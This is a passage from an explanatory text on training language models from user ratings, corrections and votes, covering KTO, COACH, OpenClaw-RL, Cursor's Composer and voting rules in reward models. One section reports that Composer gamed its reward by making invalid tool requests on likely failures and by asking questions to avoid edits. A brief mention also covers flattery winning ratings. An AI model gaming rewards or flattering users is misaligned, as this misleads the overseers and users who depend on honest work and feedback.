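which is positive if tuning has made the reply more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely. Let z₀ be the average of d over the replies that the tuned model gives. Calculating this average exactly would be slow, so the software makes a rough estimate by pairing messages with replies to other messages. KTO then gives each rated reply a value v:

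- after a thumbs-up, v = λ_D × σ(β × (d(x, y) − z₀));
- after a thumbs-down, v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − d(x, y))).

λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable replies, and σ is the same function as before. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and in practice a higher β also keeps the model closer to its starting point, much as in DPO. The loss is the average of λ_D − v for desirable (thumbs-up) replies and λ_U − v for undesirable (thumbs-down) ones. Training lowers the loss by making desirable replies more likely relative to the reference point and undesirable ones less likely.

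Developers can use the weights to compensate for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. They suggest giving thumbs-down ratings more weight when avoiding bad replies matters most, such as when the goal is to prevent toxic language.

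Because σ levels off at both ends, ratings that are very hard to fit have almost no effect on KTO training. For example, someone may have clicked thumbs-up by mistake on a reply that the model now gives a very low probability. Ignoring that click is useful, but KTO may also ignore a correct rating that is hard for the model to learn from.

KTO matched or exceeded DPO in tests with models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the positive examples. But they created the ratings from pairwise data by treating every winner as a thumbs-up and every loser as a thumbs-down. They call this assumption naive, since a losing reply may still be perfectly good.

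In a test closer to ordinary use, they also kept only one reply per message from a public dataset called OpenAssistant, which cut the training data by 72%. The language model GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the KTO-trained model's replies to the dataset's own answers about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that KTO can work without paired replies. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users, who decide for themselves which replies to rate.

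When raters contradict one another, KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards the reply that most of them prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also warn that it could make people's preferences more alike, because the models people use affect what they come to prefer.

### What people mean by a rating

In the formulas, a rating evaluates a reply, but people also use ratings to encourage a learner or direct what it does next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the software applied them to what Sophie had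 just done.

Many participants tried to use rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving it there was not a step in baking a cake, so the researchers concluded that these people were asking Sophie to pick it up. The learning software could not interpret such a request. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, a reward meant as "now take the bowl" would have reinforced putting down the eggs.

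On average, 69.8% of each participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance doesn't explain the bias. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have given fewer negative rewards because Sophie didn't react to them immediately and seemed to be ignoring them.

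Participants also gave more rewards per action as training progressed, the opposite of what happened with Cobot. In interviews, they said they did this once they realised their feedback was helping. Sophie's teachers also had one task to finish and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked, whereas Cobot's trainers were volunteers with no such target. A developer therefore can't assume that feedback always declines over time, or that more frequent ratings mean more satisfied users.

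According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the project later showed that an agent designed around these teaching habits learned faster and more effectively. This suggests that the extra meanings people put into ratings can be useful if the interface lets them express each one separately.

People also judge a learner against its earlier performance. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker first watched two rounds in which the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route, and workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

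The average rating was 9.8 after two bad rounds, −18.3 after two acceptable rounds and −10.8 after two good ones. People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. If they had rated only the amount of change, the dogs that got worse should have received the harshest ratings, but ratings for the acceptable and good groups did not reliably differ. The experiment is good evidence that people reward progress, though it doesn't show that they measure it precisely.

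MacGlashan and colleagues built this tendency into a learning method called COACH. It interprets a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward from behaving as usual from situation s onward. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner usually takes the action worth 1, the action worth 2 has an advantage (Q − V) of 1 and deserves praise. Once the learner usually takes the action worth 3, the same action has an advantage of −1 and deserves criticism.

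COACH changes the policy in proportion to the rating. Positive ratings make an action more likely, negative ones make it less likely, and the policy stays the same when the teacher gives no rating. As a good action becomes usual, its advantage over the learner's current behaviour approaches zero, and the teacher can stop praising it. This fits the decline in feedback from Users M and S, although MacGlashan and colleagues agree that fatigue can also reduce feedback. The researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. An older method called TAMER, which treats ratings as independent of the learner's current behaviour, could unlearn an action when praise for it tapered off.

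A chatbot reward model assigns one reward to each pair of message and reply. If users' expectations rise as the chatbot improves, a reply that earned a thumbs-up in January might earn a thumbs-down in June. If the two sets of ratings were mixed, a higher rating could reflect lower expectations rather than a better reply. Pairwise choices should suffer less from this problem because the rater judges both replies with the same expectations. Collecting fresh ratings for each new version, as Cursor does with implicit ratings, also helps, but it doesn't put ratings from different versions on the same scale.

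### What ratings leave out

All of these loss functions average only over recorded feedback, so they leave out people who give no rating. These gaps can be large. Most of the robot trials on Twitch received no rating, and few of the people who chatted with Neuro-sama paid to send a message.

A small sample can still be informative if it resembles the whole audience, but people choose whether to rate. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply and 700 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied readers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the developer receives 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the readers were satisfied. More readers would produce more ratings with the same bias.

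KTO's weights can balance the influence of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they can't recover the opinions of people who didn't click. To estimate those opinions, the developer could survey a random sample of users and try to persuade most of them to answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that developers may tune a model to an unrepresentative part of the population without realising it. They also suggest that thumbs could make it easier to get feedback from under-represented groups, because they are cheap to collect.

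A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also leaves out the reason for the rating. Someone may dislike an answer because it is false, too long, rude or a refusal, and each problem needs a different fix. A reward model can sometimes infer the reason from what many disliked replies have in common, but this is difficult when the possible reasons tend to occur together. For example, if accurate answers in the data are usually also long, the model may learn to reward length. The Cobot researchers avoided a similar confusion by recording recent roll calls. Without that record, the software might have learned that User O disliked roll calls in general.

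Asking people to explain their ratings would help, but it takes more effort and might reduce the number of ratings further. Developers can also look for clues in implicit feedback, such as whether the user rephrases the question. A rating also doesn't show whether the person gave it in good faith, so people could deliberately teach the system unwanted behaviour.

Ratings also leave out effects that appear later. A programmer may approve code that fails a month later, and someone may like medical advice that turns out to be wrong. Flattery can also earn a good rating at the time, a problem associated with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can pass a late reward back to earlier actions, as Cobot's software did, but someone first has to report the outcome and the developer has to connect it to the right reply. A second rating after a week or a month would capture some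 of these effects, but updates would be slower and fewer people would probably respond.

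## Learning from what users say and do

People who never rate a system still type messages, accept suggestions and ask again when an answer isn't good enough. Developers can train the system on this behavior in three ways. The system can learn to imitate what users write, use their corrections to learn better answers, or infer a reward from a user's next message or action.

### Copying users' words

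Jabberwacky, a chatbot by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, learned to talk by reusing what people typed to it. Carpenter began the project in 1988, put it online in 1997, and launched its successor, Cleverbot, in 2008. When someone types a message, Cleverbot searches its saved conversations for a similar message that it once sent, and replies with what a person answered. If Cleverbot once asked "Do you like cheese?" and someone answered "Only on toast", it may give that answer to the next person who asks it about cheese.

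By about 2016, Cleverbot was drawing on some 279 million saved interactions, 3–4% of those it had collected. At a 2011 event in India where people voted on how human their conversation partners seemed, Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the human participants 63.3%. The event version handled only one or two conversations at a time, while the public version usually handled at least 10,000, so the public version may have seemed less human.

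The method needs no rewards, but it doesn't separate good lines from bad ones. Consecutive replies may come from different users, such as a grandmother and a schoolboy, so the chatbot can contradict itself about who it is. A crowd can also feed abusive language to such a system, as happened with Tay.

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes training a neural network on players' lines from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. The game paired a player with a model, gave each a character, and set their conversation in a place such as a castle. Each spoke six times, and a second model awarded the player stars for staying in character. The first model picked its lines from a list that the team had checked for offensive language.

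The team assumed that an engaged player would say something sensible even when the model had just said something foolish, so it trained new models on the players' lines and not the old models'. A separate test supported this choice. Models had to pick the line a player had said from a set of candidates, and those trained on players' lines were right 86% of the time, compared with 74% for those trained on earlier models' lines.

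The baseline was a model trained only on about 111,000 lines written by paid crowdworkers. Given 20 candidates, it picked the player's line 81.6% of the time. Adding 50,982 lines from the game raised this to 84.6%, and adding another 180,010 raised it to 87.6%. By then 13,188 people had played. On conversations between crowdworkers, accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%, so most of the gain came from learning how players of this game talk. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers and "ur" 93 times as often, and they talked less about farming.

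The extra lines would probably have helped somewhat no matter who wrote them, but Shuster and colleagues also compared equal amounts of player and crowdworker data. Training on about 111,000 lines from players gave 83.6% accuracy on conversations from the game, compared with 80.6% for the same number from crowdworkers. Players' lines also cost a fifth as much, since the team paid only for advertisements.

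The researchers also measured how often players went on to another conversation, because predicting what a player will say is different from being enjoyable to talk to. Adding players' lines to the training data raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. Changing the game's menu to offer three ways to continue instead of one raised it by 3.3 points. Using a model about seven times larger lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but testers more often found it repetitive or boring.

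Copying users suits LIGHT because the user and the system both play characters. People talking to an assistant mostly ask for things, so an assistant that copied them would learn to ask questions instead of answering them.

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public web page, where it collected conversations and feedback from users. The model, described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. The team planned to retrain it on large batches of data from the site, so it did not change while people were talking to it. The follow-up report, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), describes BlenderBot 3x, which the team fine-tuned on these conversations and feedback after dealing with trolls among the contributors. Human evaluators judged BlenderBot 3x better than BlenderBot 3.

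That result shows that the public's data helped, but not whether the same amount of paid work would have helped more. The equal-sized comparison in LIGHT was meant to test that. The BlenderBot team still found problems in the new model's conversations. It also expected useful feedback to become harder to get as models overtake the average person in many areas, and hoped experts would contribute in their own fields.

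### Learning which questions people will answer

An agent can also ask people for the information it lacks. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an agent spent eight months posting questions such as "What type of dessert is that in the picture?" under strangers' photos on Instagram. Each question began with a statement that it came from a computer science research project. The answers became training examples for a model that answers questions about images.

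The team had to deal with the fact that people ignore questions that bore them. Its agent chose questions to raise the reward

R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. R_knowledge was high when the image model was unsure of the answer. R_interaction came from a classifier that predicted whether people would reply informatively. The researchers trained this classifier on the agent's earlier questions, counting those that brought new information as successes and all others, including those that got no reply, as failures. The agent therefore copied people's answers and also inferred a reward from whether they answered.

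As the agent asked 236,000 questions, the share that drew an informative reply rose from 22% to 33%. When the team hired people to reword questions to attract more replies, the share was 37%. The image model's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 39.4% on a test set that paid workers had labelled.

The main baseline was active learning, a standard method that asks about whatever the model is least sure of and assumes that someone will answer. It uses the same formula with α set to 0. It asked more questions than the full agent, about 275,000, but got only about 30,000 responses compared with the full agent's 70,000, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. Its questions had become long and difficult, such as one asking whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people.

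Another version used only R_interaction. It got the highest response rate of the automatic agents by repeatedly asking about colours and the time of day, but the replies barely improved the image model. A fourth agent searched all possible wordings, and its questions gradually became incoherent. Response rates for this agent and the active-learning agent fell over time, one to 6% and the other to 12.3%, though Krishna and colleagues are inconsistent about which was which.

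The experiment is good evidence that a system has to learn what people are willing to tell it as well as what it needs to know. But treating every unanswered question as a bad one also taught the agent to ask fewer "why" questions and fewer counting questions, both of which take more effort to answer. Answers to those questions may help an image model most.

### Treating a correction as a better answer

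People talking to a chatbot often say what is wrong with a reply, for example that it left out the cost. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such remarks in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model sorted the users' messages:

| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| New request | 40.40% |
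| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

More than a quarter of the messages contained some kind of correction, about 21 times as many as contained praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, corrections made up 83% of messages.

Users who correct a reply say what is wrong with it but rarely write a full replacement. The researchers therefore gave a model the original reply and the user's correction and had it write a new version. DPO needs pairs of replies to the same message, so they used the new version as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one.

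Jin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, simulating how each user would judge them. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training on the corrected replies and 52.0% after. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

The users' corrections account for only part of this gain. The team also trained a model on replies rewritten without showing the rewriter the original reply or what the user had said about it. That model won 46.3% of comparisons. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not require reading the corrections, although the team presumably still used them to choose which replies to rewrite.

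Filtering mattered even more. One filter used a reward model to discard new versions that scored lower than the originals, and a second removed poor-quality pairs. Without these filters, the gain over the untrained model shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The existing reward model therefore strongly influenced which user complaints affected training, though its standard for a good reply did not come from these users.

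To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama write new replies to go between them. A user who complained that an answer was too long was therefore referring to ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's replacement might have been short. Such mismatches probably added some of the noise that the filters had to remove.

The team also tried the method on mathematics, with simulated users who said which step of a solution looked wrong but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that pointing out a mistake can be enough to improve accuracy, at least when the complaint is right. The simulated complaints were always right because they came from human annotations of wrong solutions.

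All of this learning happened after the conversations had ended. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains if a model learned from its users while they were using it, but they did not test that.

### Inferring a reward from the next message

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that learns during use. It trains the language model behind OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a person's computer. After each reply, the software waits for the user's next message, or for the result if the agent has run a program. A second model, the judge, then scores the reply. A user's message earns the reply 1 if it thanks the agent or moves on to the next thing, −1 if it asks the agent to redo or change something, and 0 if it is ambiguous.

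If the message explains what should have been different, the judge also writes a short hint. The software shows the agent's model the same conversation with the hint added and looks at how this changes the probability of each word in its reply. In the simplest version, every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) gets the value

A = log P(word, with the hint) − log P(word, without the hint).

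Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely, so that next time the model writes as though it had already received the hint. The full method applies this to several likely words at each position. It limits A to between −1 and 1 because a single hint can cause extreme changes, and it uses whichever of several hints changes the model's likely words least.

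Nearly every message gives a score, but the score rates the whole reply with one number. Hints are rarer and identify which words to change. In the experiments, the model learned users' preferences in fewer sessions with both than with either alone.

Language models played all the users. One played a student who disliked bold text and numbered lists, one a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments at least 100 tokens long, and one a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" These preferences are simple and constant, and software can check whether a reply meets them. The simulated users also had instructions to keep asking until they got what they wanted. The experiments show that the method works when people state clearly what they want, which real users often don't.

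### Cursor's accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model learns from a keypress, which is easier to read than a sentence. The difficult part is deciding how many refusals an acceptance is worth. Suppose the reward is a when the user accepts a suggestion, −b when the user refuses it, and 0 when the editor shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

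a × p − b × (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than b / (a + b). According to Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' blog posts, Cursor aimed for a probability of at least 25%. Rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a refusal would have that effect. At that threshold users refuse three suggestions for each one they accept, and the reward still treats showing them as worthwhile. Users supply the keypresses, but the company decides how much interruption a good suggestion justifies.

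*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of Cursor's coding model, Composer, in which different users received different versions. The newer version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error. The newer version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints.

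Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. In one case, the training software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed request to read a file. Suppose Composer would fail a task 80% of the time, and the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt would average −0.6, while an invalid request would avoid the penalty. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures.

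In the second case, Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. That is true if the users' displeasure affects the reward. In both of these cases it did not, because the software discarded the evidence in the first and did not count an edit that never happened in the second.

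### From one complaint to an update

An invented example shows how these methods treat the same message. Marta is baking and asks a chatbot how many grams are in a cup of flour. The reply spends two paragraphs on the history of the cup as a unit before giving the answer, about 120 grams. She types, "Just the number, please."

Copying her words wouldn't help, since they don't answer a question about flour. If the developer uses corrections, as Jin and colleagues did, a model rewrites the reply as "About 120 grams" and the software stores the two replies as a pair, with the short one marked as preferred. Before any training, the DPO loss on this pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubled the probability of the short reply and halved that of the long one, the loss with β = 0.1 would fall only to about 0.63. Training could therefore lower the loss much more by pushing further in the same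 direction, so the filters have to catch a bad pair before this happens.

With the OpenClaw-RL method, the judge scores the long reply −1 and writes a hint such as "Give only the number." Suppose the model would start its reply with "The" 30% of the time without the hint, but only 2% of the time with it. Then A for "The" is log(0.02 / 0.30), or about −2.7, which the software limits to −1. If the hint raises the probability of "About" from 5% to 60%, A is about 2.5, which the software limits to 1. After collecting 16 samples, the software updates the model, making it a little more likely to give the number first when the next person asks for a conversion. The update may also make the model a little more likely to give a short answer to someone who asks about the history of the cup and would have enjoyed two paragraphs.

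Marta's complaint was clear and justified. If she had instead found the number and closed the window, OpenClaw-RL would have had no next message to score, and so no record that its answer was useful. Other systems treat silence as a refusal. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the reinforcement learning project RLinf, describes an imitation of Cursor's method that reports a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the suggestion is correct and the programmer needs eleven seconds to check it. Krishna and colleagues' agent treated silence the same way, though people may simply not have opened Instagram that day.

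Politeness causes the opposite mistake. Marta might type "Thanks!" and then look at the flour packet because she couldn't find the number in all that text, and the judge would score the reply 1. Changing the subject is a bigger problem because it is much more common. In WildChat, new requests outnumbered praise by about 32 to 1. The OpenClaw-RL judge is supposed to count moving on as success and an unrelated follow-up as neutral. But someone who asks about oven temperatures next may have got what she needed or given up, and she could use the same words either way.

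She might also write, "Wonderful, I was hoping for an essay." A good language model that can see the long reply would probably catch the sarcasm, but it would have a harder time with a bare "Great." In Wang and colleagues' experiments, simulated users with plain instructions wrote the messages, so the results provide little evidence of how often a judge gets this wrong.

The most damaging case is a user who is sincere and mistaken. Suppose a model gives the correct weight for a cup of flour and Marta replies, "No, a cup of flour is 250 grams." That is roughly right for water but about double the weight of flour. A judge that looks only for signs of dissatisfaction scores the correct reply −1, and a model that rewrites replies to satisfy the user produces "250 grams" as the preferred answer in a training pair. A reward model that recognizes the correct weight would reject that pair. It is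 less likely to help when it makes the same mistake as the user, or when the user has knowledge it lacks. Trusting the filter over the user keeps Marta's error out of training, but it also keeps out valid corrections from users with more expertise, such as a professional baker.

Some follow-ups are not judgements of the previous reply. If Marta asks the chatbot to change the answer to two cups, she may have decided to bake a bigger cake. The OpenClaw-RL judge has instructions to treat a change request as negative feedback, so it could penalize a reply that was right when she asked for it. The developer could tell the judge to be more lenient, but it would then miss complaints phrased as polite requests.

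### One person's copy or everyone's model

How far a mistake spreads depends on which model the software updates. If Marta has her own copy, her claim about flour can spoil only her own cakes. If she shares a model with millions of people, one wrong correction will probably have no visible effect, but a misconception that thousands of them hold could change the answer for everyone.

Wang and colleagues compared the two arrangements by counting how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to meet a user's preferences three times in a row, averaged over the three simulated users and five runs. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, programs that keep notes about the user instead of training the model.

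| Method | Shared by three users | Separate for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training a separate copy was hardly faster than keeping notes, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. It also takes a lot of computing power. The experiments used eight graphics processors to run, judge and train a model of only 4 billion parameters. Notes, however, take up space in every later prompt.

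Training had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning one user's preferences helped the model learn the others'. That seems plausible, since all three wanted a particular style of writing about schoolwork. Their preferences also applied to different tasks, so a single model could satisfy everyone. If two students had wanted opposite things from the same kind of homework answer, sharing a model would probably have slowed learning or left one of them dissatisfied. Cobot's separate policies avoided such conflicts, but most had too little feedback to learn from.

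A developer can also combine a shared model with personal notes. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, and trained one model to use these personas. Giving the trained model the personas when it replied raised its win rate on personal fit from 54.6% to 62.5%, while its win rate on following instructions fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.5%. Training the shared model on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training it on the same amount of data from ten.

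Cursor updates a single version of Composer for all its users. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward signal is noisy and takes large batches to learn from, and each of their training cycles uses billions of tokens of interaction, more than any one programmer could supply. They are exploring versions for particular organisations, whose programmers often follow the same conventions and together produce far more data than one person. In that data, a bad habit shared across an organisation would look the same as a deliberate convention.

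## Combining the votes of people who disagree

In February 2014 an anonymous programmer let viewers of a Twitch stream play the video game Pokémon Red by typing commands in the chat. More than a million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon over 17 days, all controlling the same character. Their commands weren't used to train a learning system, but the programmer tried two ways of combining them, and the game went very differently under each.

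At first the game acted on commands as they arrived, ignoring any that came in while the character was still moving. A command that 10% of players typed therefore produced roughly 10% of the moves. On the third day the character reached a path above a ledge, where a step down meant falling off and walking back round. If the path took ten steps and 10% of the moves were down, the chance of getting through without a fall would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the game had acted only on the most popular command, the 10% who typed down would have had no effect.

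Aleta and Moreno (2018), in *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, report that the crowd took over 15 hours to cross one area of the game, which a perfect player could cross in under two minutes. Deliberate troublemakers were partly responsible, but the video also reached players 20 to 30 seconds late, so even helpful commands were often out of date. In a simulation where everyone typed the best command for the character's position 25 seconds earlier, the character got stuck in a loop. Adding players who typed at random broke the loop, and the character escaped fastest when about 40% of players were random. With the same delay, following the majority would have kept the character in the loop.

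On the sixth day, after the crowd had been stuck in a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the programmer changed the rule so that the game counted commands for ten seconds and acted on the most popular one. Players protested by voting for "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly. This blocked the game for eight minutes, until the programmer restored the old rule. Two hours later the programmer let players vote on the rule itself. Majority voting, or "democracy", took effect when it had 75% of the votes (later 80%), and the old rule, "anarchy", returned when support for democracy fell below 25% (later 50%).

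Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the rule, 54% voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy, and 18% for both. Yet the crowd played most of the rest of the game under anarchy. Among those who voted only one way, 66% supported democracy, a clear majority but below the threshold. Democracy's supporters also tended to stop voting once they had won, because they wanted to play, and the smaller group then switched the game back to anarchy. With a threshold of 50%, the same audience might have seemed to want democracy.

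### The voting rule inside a reward model

A developer who trains a reward model on many people's choices is applying a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study ratings that depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks replies by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. With three options, the Borda count gives each voter's favourite 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0.

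The proof starts from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let P(a, b) be the share of people who prefer reply a to reply b. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when, for every reply a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a, b),

where both sums run over the other replies b. The right side adds up how often a actually wins, and the left side how often the reward model predicts that it will win. Because the left side rises with r(a), replies that win more comparisons in total get higher rewards. A voter's Borda points for a reply are the number of replies they rank below it, so ranking by total wins and ranking by Borda score give the same order.

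Suppose 51 people rank three replies A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. In a direct comparison, A beats B by 51 to 49. The Borda scores give a different winner:

| Reply | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins because everyone prefers it to C, while 49 people put A last. Solving the equations above gives B a reward about 0.71 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. If the untuned model gave all three replies equally often, it would give B more than 99.9% of the time after tuning with β = 0.1. If the developer had never shown C to anyone, the tuned model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

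C is nobody's favourite, yet its presence changes the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of this result, in which each comparison is weighted by how often the replies appear among the candidates. In this example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the candidates. The candidates usually come from the language model itself, so the replies it tends to produce can determine what the audience appears to want. Paraphrases cause the same problem, because ten versions of C count as ten candidates. The paper also describes a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies, but the developer first has to decide how to measure similarity.

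Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training, and treat the minority's choices as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so the result is reversed and A now wins.

Either winner is reasonable. Nobody ranks B last, whereas choosing A would give 49 people the reply they like least to satisfy a majority of two. The usual objection to the Borda count is that it favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

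The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reply any reward. Real reward models must generalise from limited data, so their rankings can differ from the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model that adds up a fixed set of features can rank one reply above another that every rater preferred.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money to attend college.

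Suppose that 80 of 100 users find the information a small nuisance and each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it, while the other 20 each gain 10 points. Showing it has a total benefit of 120 points (20 × 10 − 80 × 1), but users would vote against it by 80 to 20. Tuning with a low β could then remove almost all mention of the grant from the chatbot's answers.

More ratings of the same kind would not help. If the 20 users gained only 0.1 points each, showing the information would lower the total benefit by 78 points, but the votes would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

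The developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 5. Halpern and colleagues mention less direct evidence of strength of feeling, such as how long someone takes to choose. They also cite work showing that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can reveal the types of people in the audience and their proportions, if people's preferences have a suitable structure.

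Giving more weight to strong feelings can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. In the grant example, the minority with strong feelings has a real need, but on another question it might be a group that is furious about any answer it disagrees with.

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model estimate a range of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the reply or judge it by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. Differences between replies explained 0.53 of the variation in reward for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings. The method thus detected that the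 data mixed two standards without being given labels for them.

The researchers then scored each reply near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly object to. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68%. This caution suits safety, where one serious objection may be a good reason to avoid a reply. On a controversial question, where any substantive answer will displease somebody, it could favour evasive answers.

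### People who rate more often than others

The usual loss functions average over ratings, so a person who rates 40 replies has about 40 times the influence of a person who rates one. Suppose 950 of a chatbot's 1,000 genuine users give one rating each, 570 for short answers and 380 for long ones. The other 50 users give 40 ratings each, all for long answers. Then 57% of users prefer short answers, but 81% of the ratings (2,380 of 2,950) favour long ones.

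Real audiences can be this uneven. One resident gave Cobot nearly a fifth of its feedback. Aleta and Moreno found that at the ledge in Twitch Plays Pokémon, 64% of players sent four commands or fewer, while 11% sent 15 or more. The ranges they give imply that the most active 11% sent at least 34% of the commands and the least active 64% sent at most 30%.

This mattered little at the ledge, because occasional and active players sent much the same mix of commands. It mattered more in the later votes between anarchy and democracy. On the two days that Aleta and Moreno examined, occasional voters chose differently from active ones, but removing the occasional voters' votes would not have changed the result.

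A developer can limit how many of each person's ratings count. In the example with 1,000 users, short answers win by 570 to 530 with a limit of three, but long answers win by 580 to 570 with a limit of four. The developer could instead give each person a total weight of one, however many ratings they submit. This treats people equally, but it discards information when the enthusiasts are the only ones who have rated replies on some subject. It also relies on each account belonging to a different person, so fake accounts would undermine it.

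Giving every rater equal weight may not be the right aim, either. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that some raters have more experience than others, and that some are influenced by other raters, so their ratings are not independent evidence. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to this feedback.

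### When honest ratings don't pay

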